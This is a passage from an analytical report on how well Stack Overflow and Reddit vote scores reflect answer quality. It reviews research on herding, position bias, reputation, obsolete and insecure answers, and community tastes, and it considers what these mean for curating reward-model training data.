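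The instruments for this estimate were the total views, favourites, votes, comments and answers on all the questions that the answerer had previously answered. They were meant to capture the luck of answering popular questions, which earns people more badges without their being more skilled. But these totals also rise with the number of questions answered, so someone who has answered 500 ordinary questions can have a higher total than someone who has answered five popular ones. Dev and colleagues had rejected the number of past answers as an instrument because practice may make people better at answering. The totals have the same problem, which would make badges look more influential than they are, so an average per question would have been safer.

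The paper's estimates depend heavily on the choice of instrument, which is another reason for caution. If every instrument were valid and badges had the same effect for every author, each instrument should give roughly the same estimate. For gold badges on Mathematics, the estimate is 0.234 using total views alone, 0.154 using total comments alone, and 0.133 using all five totals together, each with a margin of about 0.002. These are all higher than the 0.086 from ordinary regression, but skill could be inflating every one of them.

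Hiding the author's name is a more direct test. *Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) reports a long experiment on a social news site that randomly varied whether viewers could see who had written a comment. In the version that *New Working Paper* (Taylor, 2014) describes, a random 5% of viewers couldn't see the name on any given comment. Votes varied with how much the commenter had written, the commenter's reputation, and whether the commenter and the viewer had voted for each other. Visible names accounted for 28% to 61% of that variation.

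Names therefore matter a good deal, but the variation that remained when they were hidden probably reflects real differences in what people wrote. A curator who removed everything associated with reputation would discard some useful information about quality as well as the bias.

Reputation bias may be harder for a reward model to average out than luck in timing. Experienced members tend to have recognisable habits, such as how they format code or open an answer. If their names attract extra votes, those habits will correlate with higher scores across many threads.

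### Being early, being busy and being missed

An answer can only collect votes from people who visit after it appears. Suppose 600 people view a question on its first day and 400 over the following year. An answer posted within minutes can reach almost all 1,000, and one posted on the second day at most 400. If 5% of the people who see each answer upvote it and nobody downvotes, the expected scores are about 50 and 20. The actual gap will probably be wider, because the early answer will already be at the top when the late one arrives.

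On the 250 sites in *The Myopia of Crowds*, the median wait was 2.8 hours for a first answer and 4.5 hours for the answer the asker eventually accepted. A careful answer that takes an evening to write can easily arrive after the asker's problem is solved. Yet an answer's age and arrival order did little to predict the next vote once the model included its position and other characteristics. Being early seems to help mostly by giving an answer time to build up votes and reach a good position.

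The tied answers on Stack Overflow partly support this. When only two or three answers were visible, voters favoured the older of the tied pair. With more answers, they increasingly favoured the newer one. This is likely because a newer answer with the same score has earned it in less time, so a tie in a busy thread is weak evidence that the newer answer is better.

Traffic to a question raises the scores of all its answers and can hide other biases. On Super User, Dev and colleagues' ordinary estimate for gold badges rises from 0.106 to 0.175 when they account for the question's views. This suggests that people with gold badges tended to answer less-visited questions, so low traffic hid part of their advantage. A minimum score would therefore undervalue the work of members who answer obscure questions.

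Some good posts get almost no attention. Eric Gilbert studied popular links on Reddit's picture board, r/pics, and found that users had overlooked 52% of them the first time someone submitted them. The same links did well later, so they can't have been bad. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, points out that one picture board isn't representative of the whole site, and reports that more than half of all Reddit posts go ignored. That figure includes plenty of posts that deserved to be ignored, whereas Gilbert's includes only links that users later liked.

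Nieman Lab lists some of Gilbert's possible explanations, including the time of day, how well the poster knew Reddit's communities, and a better pitch on the second attempt. A better title is a real improvement, so a repeat submission isn't always a fair comparison with the first. Timing and the poster's knowledge of Reddit have more to do with who happened to see the link.

A curator who keeps only high-scoring answers for imitation training loses some good answers that few people saw, but the remaining examples are no worse. With preference pairs, an answer that few people saw can become the losing half of a pair, which trains the reward model to score it lower. About 22% of answers on the technical sites in *The Myopia of Crowds* had no votes at all, and treating them as rejected mistakes a lack of votes for disapproval.

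### Herding or position?

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor found that one artificial upvote raised final scores by 25%, while Burghardt and colleagues found no detectable effect of the score once they held position fixed. The experiments measured different things, so the results need not conflict.

On the news site in the 2013 experiment, votes didn't move comments up or down the page, so a changed score could affect only readers' opinions. In the experiment with paid workers, the answer with the higher score always appeared above the others, so anything workers inferred from seeing that an answer was ahead counted as an effect of position. The experiment could measure a separate effect of score only by whether a leading answer did better with 90 votes than with 60. Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that their design didn't fully separate score and position, but say that early results from experiments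 in which the two were unrelated also showed little effect of score alone.

The tasks were different too. Workers had to choose exactly one answer to every question, while readers of a news site can vote on as many comments as they like or on none. The artificial upvote made those readers more likely to vote, an effect that an experiment can't detect if everyone must choose. Quality was also easier to judge in answers about English usage than in the political and business discussions where the 2013 experiment found herding.

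The 2013 experiment was also much larger, covering more than 100,000 comments. Workers in the study with invented scores made about 600 choices between two answers and 1,700 among eight, so that study could have missed a modest effect.

In a single experiment, Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, found that a story's position and the visibility of earlier votes both affected how many votes it received. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to recommend stories from a list of 100 science articles. One group saw the stories in random order without vote counts, which let the researchers estimate each story's appeal and how much attention each position received. They then compared those estimates with the votes stories got when workers could see earlier votes.

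Position mattered most. The best quarter of positions got about four times as much attention as the worst quarter, while the most appealing quarter of stories was about three times as appealing as the least appealing quarter. Herding had a smaller but substantial effect. Stories whose displayed vote counts were in the highest quarter of the range got about twice as many votes, relative to what their appeal and position predicted, as those in the lowest quarter.

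Herding also changed what people thought of stories they had opened. Workers recommended 50% of the stories they opened without vote counts and 66% with them. Hogg and Lerman found that most individual stories also had higher recommendation rates when counts were shown, so the increase wasn't just because workers opened better stories. Position can't explain this part, because the workers had already found and clicked on the stories.

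Despite this, visible counts did no detectable harm to the overall ranking. When the most recently recommended story moved to the top, the correlation between votes and appeal was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. When everyone saw the same fixed order, it was only 0.45 without counts and 0.34 with them. The order made much more difference than the counts did. Position probably matters more in a list of 100 stories than in a thread of three answers, but the list is a fair model of a long Reddit thread.

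Since 2013, Reddit moderators have been able to hide comment scores for a fixed period, according to Tausczik and Cupani's *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*. In communities that do so, the score can't influence early readers' votes, but they may still see the comments in an order that depends on votes.

The balance between position bias and herding also varies across Stack Exchange communities. Liu and colleagues modeled the sequence of votes in the 120 largest communities, with separate terms for an answer's position and its earlier votes. Mathematical communities such as MathOverflow showed strong herding but were less sensitive to position, while politics and philosophy showed weak herding and high sensitivity to position. Communities that discuss how the sites are run showed little of either bias.

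Surprisingly, this puts the strongest herding in subjects where answers can be checked, the opposite of what the 2013 experiment would suggest, but the two studies use different measures. Liu and colleagues had no record of people who read an answer without voting, so their model estimates only whether a cast vote was up or down. If being at the top doubled both upvotes and downvotes, the answer's score would double, but the model would not register any position bias. Their results are therefore better evidence that communities differ than of how much any one community inflates its top answers, and an adjustment estimated on Mathematics shouldn't be applied to Politics.

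## How well do scores track quality and correctness?

Early votes, page position and reputation all distort scores, but distorted scores may still rank most answers correctly. Researchers could test this by comparing scores with what readers would prefer if each judged alone, what an expert would choose, or what is true or works. These standards can conflict. For example, a programmer whose app can't connect to a server may welcome code that switches off the security check, and other readers may upvote it, but a security expert would reject it.

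### What readers would choose on their own

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to collect preferences free of herding and position effects. Players saw two images with their titles, both from the same Reddit picture board, one of eight in the study. They chose the image they preferred and guessed which had more votes on Reddit. The guess was meant mainly to make the game fun. The program chose the pairs, put the images on the left or right at random, and hid the scores until the player had answered. The game collected 20,674 choices from 2,660 people in early 2017, about 50 for each of 400 pairs.

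In 68% of the pairs (±4.6 points), most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score, compared with 50% expected by chance. When one image was in the top 5% of its board and the other in the bottom half, the majority agreed with Reddit in nearly 90% of pairs, though there were few such pairs. A single player's preference matched the Reddit order only 54% of the time.

The low figure for individuals shows that people were often split, so the majority is also an imperfect standard. If 55% of all potential viewers prefer one image, a panel of 50 will favour the other about a quarter of the time. Some of the mismatches are therefore the panel's errors, not Reddit's. If the panel found the true favourite in 90% of pairs, and its errors were unrelated to Reddit's, a 68% match would mean that Reddit picked the true favourite about 73% of the time.

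Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion without asking anyone for an opinion. For about two weeks in 2014, Stoddard recorded the votes and positions of posts every ten minutes on five subreddits and on Hacker News, a site for technology news. The aim was to estimate the score each post would have received if equal numbers of people had seen it, with no earlier votes on display. The full model was

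$$v_{it} \sim \text{Poisson}\big(\exp(q_i + p_{it} + \beta_1\,\text{age}_{it} + \beta_2 \log S_{it})\big),$$

where $v_{it}$ is the number of votes that post $i$ received in interval $t$, $q_i$ is its quality, $p_{it}$ is the effect of its position, and $S_{it}$ is its score at the time. The Poisson distribution is a standard model for counts. Suppose posts in 40th place usually get a tenth as many votes as posts in 10th place. With age and score equal, a post that gets 5 votes in 40th place then has the same estimated quality as one that gets 50 in 10th.

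Stoddard tested a version of the method on the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues. Using only data from the worlds with visible download counts, it predicted very well the songs' relative success among listeners who saw no counts. On the news sites, the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 for Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the subreddits. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. It was rare for a mediocre post to become highly popular or for an excellent one to get a low score.

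Glenski and colleagues call Reddit scores relatively poor predictors of preference, while Stoddard calls the link between popularity and quality surprisingly strong. The numbers are much closer than the descriptions. If quality and score follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution after suitable rescaling, a rank correlation $\rho$ implies that the share of random pairs in the right order is

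$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right).$$

A correlation of 0.54 corresponds to two rankings agreeing on the order of 69% of pairs, and a correlation of 0.80 corresponds to 80%. For r/pics, the only board in both studies, Stoddard's correlation of 0.63 corresponds to 72%. The game's 68% is only slightly lower, and its pairs were harder than random ones because most had similar scores.

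Stoddard's figures may also be somewhat too high. The quality estimates come from the same votes as the scores, so any distortion the model fails to remove can count as quality. For r/pics and r/news, Stoddard dropped the term for the displayed score because it produced implausible position effects, so the quality estimates for those two boards can include herding. The study also covers only posts that got some attention. Users posted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the two weeks, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking.

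The two studies suggest that scores rank roughly seven in ten pairs as independent readers would, and a much larger share when the gap in scores is very wide. Glenski and colleagues conclude that differences within the top quarter of scores aren't meaningful, which matters to a curator who pairs the two highest-scoring answers in a thread. However, neither study tested answers to questions, and readers may judge explanations more or less consistently than pictures.

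### What experts would choose

Independent readers can still be wrong about facts. Stanford warns in the description of its Reddit preference dataset that the preferred comment isn't necessarily more factual. The dataset includes 23,287 pairs from a legal advice board and 7,219 from a board where people ask doctors questions, and few voters can tell whether a legal or medical answer is right.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields to compare pairs of Reddit answers, one with many upvotes and one with fewer. The questions came from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, and r/AskHistorians. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

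| Field | Experts | Questions | Judgements favouring the higher-voted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 5 | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Technology and computing | 1 | 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Votes agreed with experts 62.4% of the time on average across fields. With only 65 questions, that figure could easily be off by 12 points in either direction, so the true rate might be barely better than chance or as high as about three in four. The samples for individual fields are too small to rank the fields, and the law figure is based on one person's opinion of ten pairs. Experts in the same field also disagreed with one another fairly often, so no set of labels could have matched them all.

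The experts' written reasons suggest what voters overlook. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of them with 50 that crowd workers wrote for an earlier project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times, and experts were twice as likely to base their choice on whether an answer was complete. Both groups cared about how easy an answer was to follow, but crowd workers gave more weight to brevity and specific details. The groups judged different questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, it fits the obvious explanation that a reader who doesn't know the subject can tell whether an answer is clear but not what it leaves out.

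The experts also compared highly upvoted answers with those of a GPT-3 model, now several generations old, and preferred the model's answers 61.8% of the time on average. A high score evidently didn't mean an answer was hard to improve on. History was the exception, where experts chose the human answer in about three quarters of cases.

### Popular code that isn't safe

Programming allows a stricter test, because researchers can check code against known faults. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected Java snippets from Stack Overflow that seemed to involve security and appeared in similar form more than once on the site. They checked all 8,690 by hand and found that only 3,121 involved security. Those came from 1,429 answers, of which 644 (45%) contained insecure code. Among answers about SSL and TLS, the protocols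 that encrypt web connections, 355 of 505 (70%) did.

Insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure answers 5, probably because a few insecure answers were very popular. A test that compares ranks, which limits the effect of a few very high scores, found no difference between the groups (p = 0.97), so the score of a typical answer in this sample gave no useful information about its security.

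Acceptance was no better a guide to security. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 were insecure, again 45%. Authors with at least 20,000 reputation points did somewhat better, but 71 of their 208 answers (34%) were insecure.

These comparisons are between answers in different threads, and the threads with insecure answers had about twice as many views. They show that a minimum score won't keep insecure code out of a training set, but not how often an insecure answer outscores a secure one in the same thread, which a curator making preference pairs would need to know.

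The largest group of insecure snippets shows the reason for the failure. It consists of 32 near-copies of code that makes a program trust any server. The code removes the connection error the asker noticed, but it also lets an attacker impersonate the server, which nobody notices during testing. Askers accepted 13 of these answers, and 25 of the 32 had no warning in the answer or its comments.

Vulnerable code spreads because it is useful. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019) traced 99 vulnerable Stack Overflow snippets to 2,859 GitHub projects.

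### Why outdated answers stay on top

Some of the insecure answers followed accepted practice when they were posted. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 in Fischer and colleagues' sample, six used MD5, a method for making a short fingerprint of a file or password, and four used an early version of TLS. Both had turned out to be unsafe by 2012. People who upvoted those answers in 2009 may have judged them sensibly, but their votes still count today. News of MD5's flaw also spread slowly, and the number of answers recommending MD5 peaked in 2014.

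Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, studied what happens after someone points out that an answer is out of date. They found 52,177 answers with comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "obsolete", and checked a sample by hand until they had 669 that were obsolete. Users had updated only 20.5% of these and had posted a new answer in response to 6.3%. These responses took 118 days on average.

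About 44% of the 52,177 flagged answers were accepted answers, and Zhang and colleagues found no case in which the asker moved the checkmark after the comment. Another problem was outdated citations to RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. Newer RFCs had replaced the ones cited in 10,793 answers, and users had updated only 611 of those answers, or 5.7%.

The study doesn't measure how common obsolete answers are, because it started from answers that a commenter had called obsolete. Even for Node.js, the topic with the highest rate, only 0.36% of answers had such a comment, but the true share of obsolete answers must be higher, since many will have no comment. In 58.4% of cases the comment came within a day of posting, so the answer was probably out of date from the start. In the hand-checked sample, 63.8% of the obsolete answers still worked for people using older software.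 A model trained on them would learn correct information about old versions but might present it as current advice.

An outdated answer keeps its lead because a score is a running total that never expires. Suppose the old answer is ahead of a newer, correct one by $L$ points. Each year $n_1$ people see the old answer and $n_2$ see the new one, with net approval per viewer of $a_1$ and $a_2$. The new answer catches up after

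$$t = \frac{L}{n_2 a_2 - n_1 a_1} \text{ years,}$$

provided the denominator is positive. Say the lead is 300 points. The old answer is at the top, where 2,000 people a year see it, and it still gains a net 0.5% of them because many use older software or don't know it is out of date. Half of those people scroll down to the new answer, and 2% of them upvote it. The old answer gains 10 points a year and the new one 20, so catching up takes 30 years, even though the new answer wins over four times as large a share of its readers. If everyone saw both answers, it would still take ten years.

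That calculation assumes a steady number of visitors. If that number halves every year, the new answer closes the gap by 10 points in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third. The gap closes by only 20 points in total, so the new answer never catches up.

### Fewer fresh votes

Stack Overflow's long decline continued after July 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, a German news article, gives these monthly counts of new questions from the site's public database:

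| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (launch of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The exact question counts depend on when someone runs the query, but the trend is the same. For July 2026, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* has a higher count than the 1,175 that Cornelißen found later.

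Votes on Stack Overflow needn't fall as fast as questions, because people can vote on old answers without asking anything. PPC Land points out that the site could lose almost all new contributions and still have many readers for its archive of about 36 million answers. But votes were already falling sharply by 2023. A member commenting on Stack Overflow's post about its traffic used the site's analytics to estimate that upvotes and acceptances had dropped by 60% to 80% since May 2020. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?* put the loss of traffic at about 35% and found the drop in questions and upvotes more worrying, though Stack Overflow engineers said they weren't seeing such a dramatic fall internally. These figures are old and informal, and questions have since fallen by about 99% from their level when ChatGPT launched.

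Fewer votes cause two problems for a curator. Scores on older answers increasingly reflect what programmers thought years ago, because fewer people are voting for better answers. Scores on new answers depend on very few voters, so luck and early votes matter more. In van de Rijt's study, crowds needed hundreds of choices to overturn a false lead, and a question posted in 2026 may never get that many readers.

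The remaining voters may also differ from earlier ones. According to a company statement reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), 64% of surveyed developers said they visited less often for simple questions, and some said they came to check answers written by AI. Those who come to check answers could be unusually careful voters. But *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) reports research suggesting that expert contributors are leaving such communities, and experts are the most likely to notice a subtle error.

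### Which questions suit votes best?

Votes are most reliable when readers can check the quality the curator cares about before they vote and the answer doesn't go out of date. A fix for a common error in a stable programming language meets both conditions, as does an explanation of a settled fact if the curator mainly wants clarity. On questions of taste, such as which joke is funnier, readers' preferences are the standard, so only unequal exposure and herding distort the votes. In every case, a wide score gap between two answers that many people have seen is much better evidence of a difference in quality than a narrow gap.

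Moderation probably also helps scores track quality. On r/AskHistorians, moderators expect answers to cite sources, so voters choose among answers that have already met a standard. This may be why the historians in the expert study agreed with the votes so often, though five questions are too few to confirm this.

Votes are least reliable when a bad answer seems to work. Bad legal and medical advice often does, because the harm may come months later to someone who never returns to the thread. Votes are also unreliable for answers about fast-changing tools such as Node.js and Android, since an answer can collect hundreds of votes and then become outdated.

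Scores from the same forum can be more trustworthy for some questions than for others, even though they look the same. On Stack Overflow, readers can run code that sorts a list and see whether the list is in order. If they run code that stores passwords, they can see that users can log in, but not whether the passwords are stored securely.

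## Which values and habits do communities reward?

Many forum questions, such as how to deal with a difficult sister or whether to leave a job, have no correct answer to check a score against. Readers upvote the replies they like best, and a model trained on those votes can learn whatever the popular replies have in common, including a confident tone or a good joke.

Researchers have usually looked for such preferences by choosing a feature in advance, such as politeness, and checking whether it is more common in winning answers. This approach misses any preference they didn't think to test. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that generates the list of features itself.

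### Finding features nobody chose in advance

The method works on preference pairs and has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives a representation of how the two answers differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, compresses that difference into 32 features and tries to rebuild the original from them. Only about four of the 32 may be non-zero for a typical pair, which pushes each feature towards one recognisable kind of difference, such as a joke in one answer and not the other.
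3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes in plain language what separates the answers. A smaller model then applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if those judgements match its values significantly better than chance.
4. A regression estimates whether answers with more of the feature tend to win.

The first three steps don't use the votes at all. The fourth fits

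$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $z_j$ is positive if answer A has more of feature $j$ than answer B and negative if it has less, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. Including $\ell$ holds length fixed. Without it, any feature that is common in long answers would get the credit for length bias.

Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate. An effect of +10 points means that, at equal length, an answer with more of the feature wins about 55% of the time and an answer with less of it about 45%.

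### What won on Reddit

The Reddit pairs came from a newer version of the Stanford dataset. The researchers kept only pairs in which the winner had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser, and took no more than 1,000 pairs from any subreddit. They also tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so the results apply to subjective questions and not to most questions on Stack Overflow.

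| What the reply does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 |
| Gives a long, detailed explanation or a personal anecdote | +29 |
| Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance | +10 |
| Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Leaves out measurements, exact data and links | +7 |
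| Makes a joke or one-liner instead of giving detailed guidance | +3 |
| Gives cautionary and corrective advice | 0 |
| Gives a brief reply without substance | −12 |

The two largest effects are for direct advice and full explanations, which most developers would want. The less welcome habits have smaller effects. Only 12 of the 25 Reddit features passed the paper's strict significance test, and an effect of 3 points is weak evidence that voters like jokes. But Zhou and colleagues, who built LIMA, also remarked that witty comments on Reddit often get more votes than informative ones.

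The descriptions are also rough, and some of them conflict. Responses that offered encouragement or anecdotes instead of guidance gained 10 points, but general advice without anecdotes gained 7. A "long, detailed explanation" did very well, while "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lost 10 points. A short description can't fully capture the pattern it summarises, so one row isn't enough to conclude that Reddit prefers stories to advice.

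All these results are correlations. People who know the answer may write more definitively and also give better advice, so voters could be rewarding the advice rather than the tone. Movva and colleagues point out that this matters little for training, because a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the votes.

### The same habits in other datasets

The researchers compared Reddit with other sources on a dozen general features. A language model marked which answer in each pair showed more of each feature, using 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements of chatbot answers. An informal tone was the most disliked feature in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion.

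Reddit voters favoured replies that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, while annotators for another dataset, Community Alignment, disliked them. Developers who worry about flattering chatbots might prefer Reddit's labels in this respect. Annotators outside forums can also prefer confidence. HH-RLHF's annotators marked answers down by 14 points for expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question. On contentious subjects, PRISM's annotators leaned the other way and marked answers down by 8 points for giving definitive opinions.

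These contrasts don't isolate the effect of who was judging, because the material being judged also differed. The Reddit pairs are comments that people wrote for each other, and the other datasets contain chatbot answers to different questions. One person could reasonably like a joke from a stranger in a busy thread and dislike a joke from a chatbot they had asked for help. Even so, a developer who mixes forum votes with annotators' judgements, as Meta did for *Llama 2*, may be training the reward model to both favour and penalise the same habit.

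### Local tastes

Reddit also has many different audiences. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested how well models can predict what particular subreddits like. They collected 75,000 comments from 2016 and 2017, split equally among 15 subreddits about games, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. They labeled a comment high if its score was in the top 5% for its subreddit and low if it was below the 70th percentile, and dropped everything in between.

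They measured success mainly by AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one high comment and one low comment at random. If $f$ is the model's rating, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(f(\text{high}) > f(\text{low})\big).$$

A model that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always rates the high comment above the low one gets 1.

| Model | AUROC |
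|---|---|
| Low toxicity alone | 0.45 |
| Best prompted model (GPT-4o with community description and parent comment) | 0.62 |
| Best small language model fine-tuned on the data, with the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, one model trained on all communities | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, a separate model for each community | 0.74 |

In the first row, a program that preferred less toxic comments did slightly worse than guessing, so civility and popularity are evidently different. With the simplest prompts, the general-purpose models also missed more than 80% of the high-scoring comments. The researchers reviewed 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short, witty or casually profane comments that the community had upvoted.

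The prompted models are no longer current, and the measure put them at a disadvantage. They rated each comment only high or low, so all comments with the same rating were tied, whereas ModernBERT gave graded scores. But the fine-tuned small models also rated comments only high or low and still reached 0.71, so they learned something from training on the votes that prompting didn't provide.

*VASTU* presents the results as evidence that each community needs its own model. For ModernBERT, the advantage of separate models is only 0.01, which is small compared with the variation between communities. But each separate model had about 4,000 training comments, while the shared model had about 60,000. The separate models matched the shared one with a fifteenth of the data, which suggests that local examples are much more informative.

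The same kind of wording can have opposite effects in different communities, which is the clearest sign of local norms. One study examined which features one of its simpler models relied on in each type of community.

| Wording | Predicts high scores in | Predicts low scores in |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, politeness and support | Advice | Games, science, politics |
| "I" and "me" | Advice | Science, questions and answers |
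| Questions | Science, questions and answers | Advice, politics |

If a curator pools these communities without giving the reward model each comment's source, the model will average such effects. It could then slightly reward or slightly penalize a supportive tone, depending mostly on how much of the data comes from advice threads.

*VASTU*'s measure of community value may partly reflect exposure, because its labels compare comments from anywhere in a subreddit and so also depend on how many people read each thread. A model can partly predict these labels by learning which subjects attract many readers. This may be one reason showing the fine-tuned models the parent comment helped so much, since it gives clues about the thread as well as the conversation. The paper acknowledges that visibility, timing and bandwagon effects influence its labels, but doesn't measure how much.

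Comparing replies within a thread avoids this problem. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on their Reddit pairs reached 0.83, and a simple model using only the 32 plain-language features reached 0.72. The features account for about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third comes from patterns in the text that the features don't capture.

### Does wording matter once timing and reputation are fixed?

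Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, tried to separate the effect of wording from some of the distortions in votes. They studied posts, not replies, made in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. They compared posts with scores in the top quarter to posts from the same subreddit and day with scores in the bottom half. They also adjusted for the hour of posting and for the author's account age, posting frequency and scores on earlier posts.

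The results are odds ratios for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, which is a typical difference between posts. A quarter of the posts compared were high-scoring, so the starting odds were 1 to 3. An odds ratio of 1.40 means that a post's chance of a high score rises from 25% to about 32%.

| Feature of the post | Odds ratio | Chance of a high score, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
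| Invites broad discussion instead of asking for narrow help | 1.43 | 32% |
| Is easy to read | 1.40 | 32% |
| Uses hedging words such as "maybe" | 0.97 | 24% |
| Is toxic | 0.95 | 24% |
| Contains many questions | 0.71 | 19% |

Clear writing greatly improves a post's odds of a high score, and hedging lowers them only slightly. Accounts less than 90 days old had only 6% lower odds of a high score than older accounts with similar posts, and the newer accounts gained more from writing clearly.

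The paper describes these effects as causal, assuming that no unmeasured factor affects both the wording and the score. That assumption is hard to accept in full, because people who write clearly may also have more interesting things to say, and the analysis doesn't measure how good their ideas are. The estimates also include any extra upvotes a post gets because earlier upvotes brought it more readers, so they overstate how much each reader cares about readability. A post full of questions is usually a request for help, so its low score is weak evidence about whether an answer should contain questions.

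Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, offer evidence closer to what a curator of answers needs. They mainly study Reddit Answers, the site's AI search tool, which finds threads on a topic and summarizes them. For this they collected 337,690 threads containing 14.68 million comments. They also ran a regression to test which features of a comment's wording went with a higher vote rank within its thread. Ranking within threads removes differences in popularity between threads, but the regression doesn't adjust for when a comment was posted or where it appeared on the page.

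More formal comments ranked higher, and comments with more personal experience or more positive emotion ranked lower. Negative or toxic comments ranked very slightly higher. The toxicity coefficient was 0.011 on a scale where 1 is the distance from the bottom of a thread to the top.

The three studies of wording agree on less than one might expect. In this table, the reply pairs come from Movva and colleagues, the posts from *The Language of Approval*, and the whole threads from *The Wisdom of the Loudest*.

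| Habit | Reply pairs | Posts | Whole threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Less popular | Slightly less popular | Not reported |
| Informality | More popular | Slightly less popular | Less popular |
| Personal experience | Mixed | Little effect | Less popular |
| Toxicity | Not reported | Less popular | Very slightly more popular |

The results on informality and experience probably conflict partly because the studies used different comments. Every reply pair includes at least one comment with 10 or more upvotes, while whole threads also contain many replies to replies, such as "Thank you, that happened to me too". These are warm, personal and informal, but they get few votes because few people read that deep into a thread. They could make a personal tone look unpopular even if voters had nothing against it. Length could also contribute, because the reply-pair study held it fixed and the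 within-thread regression apparently didn't.

The evidence is most consistent for hedging, though it comes from only two of the studies and the effect on posts was tiny. For informality and personal stories, the effect on a training set probably depends on which subreddits the curator selects and whether the data includes nested replies.

### Who votes, and who gets outvoted

Scores reflect voters' preferences, such as a taste for formality or jokes, but don't identify the voters. Stack Overflow's old reputation thresholds for voting reveal a little about them, but a curator who downloads scores gets no record of their ages, countries or politics. Even an accurate survey of a site's visitors wouldn't be enough to describe its voters, because most visitors never vote and those who do may not be typical.

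The Community Alignment dataset includes information about its annotators. Those of different ages, genders and education levels differed in how much they disliked answers written as paragraphs instead of lists, and reactions to answers that stressed environmental sustainability varied with country and politics. If those groups vote at different rates on a forum, the scores will reflect the mix of voters as well as the quality of the answers. Without knowing who voted, a curator can't reweight the scores to match a wider population.

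Even a perfectly representative set of voters would leave minorities with less influence than their numbers suggest. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, against the general trend. Imagine a forum where 18% of voters always choose the answer in paragraphs and 82% always choose the list. If one randomly chosen person judged each pair, lists would win 82% of the time, and a reward model could represent that accurately with a gap of

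$$\log\frac{0.82}{0.18} \approx 1.5.$$

If nine people vote on each pair and the label goes to the answer most of them choose, lists win about 99% of the pairs, and the gap that fits the labels rises to about 4.4. Nearly a fifth of the voters prefer paragraphs, but paragraphs win only about one label in 80. Adding voters makes this mismatch worse, though it would improve the labels if the question had a correct answer and most people could recognise it.

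Downvotes can push a minority view lower still. Suppose 70% of a forum's readers hold one opinion and 30% hold another. Each reader has a 10% chance of upvoting an answer they agree with and a 5% chance of downvoting one they don't. If 1,000 people see both answers, the expected scores are

$$S_{\text{majority}} = 1000\,(0.7 \times 0.10 - 0.3 \times 0.05) = 55,$$
$$S_{\text{minority}} = 1000\,(0.3 \times 0.10 - 0.7 \times 0.05) = -5.$$

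Almost a third of readers agree with the second answer, but it has the score one would expect for spam. Anthropic's conversion would give it a −1, the same as an answer with a hundred more downvotes than upvotes. It would also move down the page.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* cites earlier findings that ranking comments by popularity can overrepresent majority views and fill the top of the page with near-duplicates. A system that uses the scores can narrow the range of views further. In the threads that Reddit Answers retrieved, 5.1% of comments had a score of zero or below, compared with only 0.53% of the comments it used.

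### From habits to values

These habits may reflect three values, which the measurements support to very different degrees: confidence over hedging, wit over care, and local consensus over dissent.

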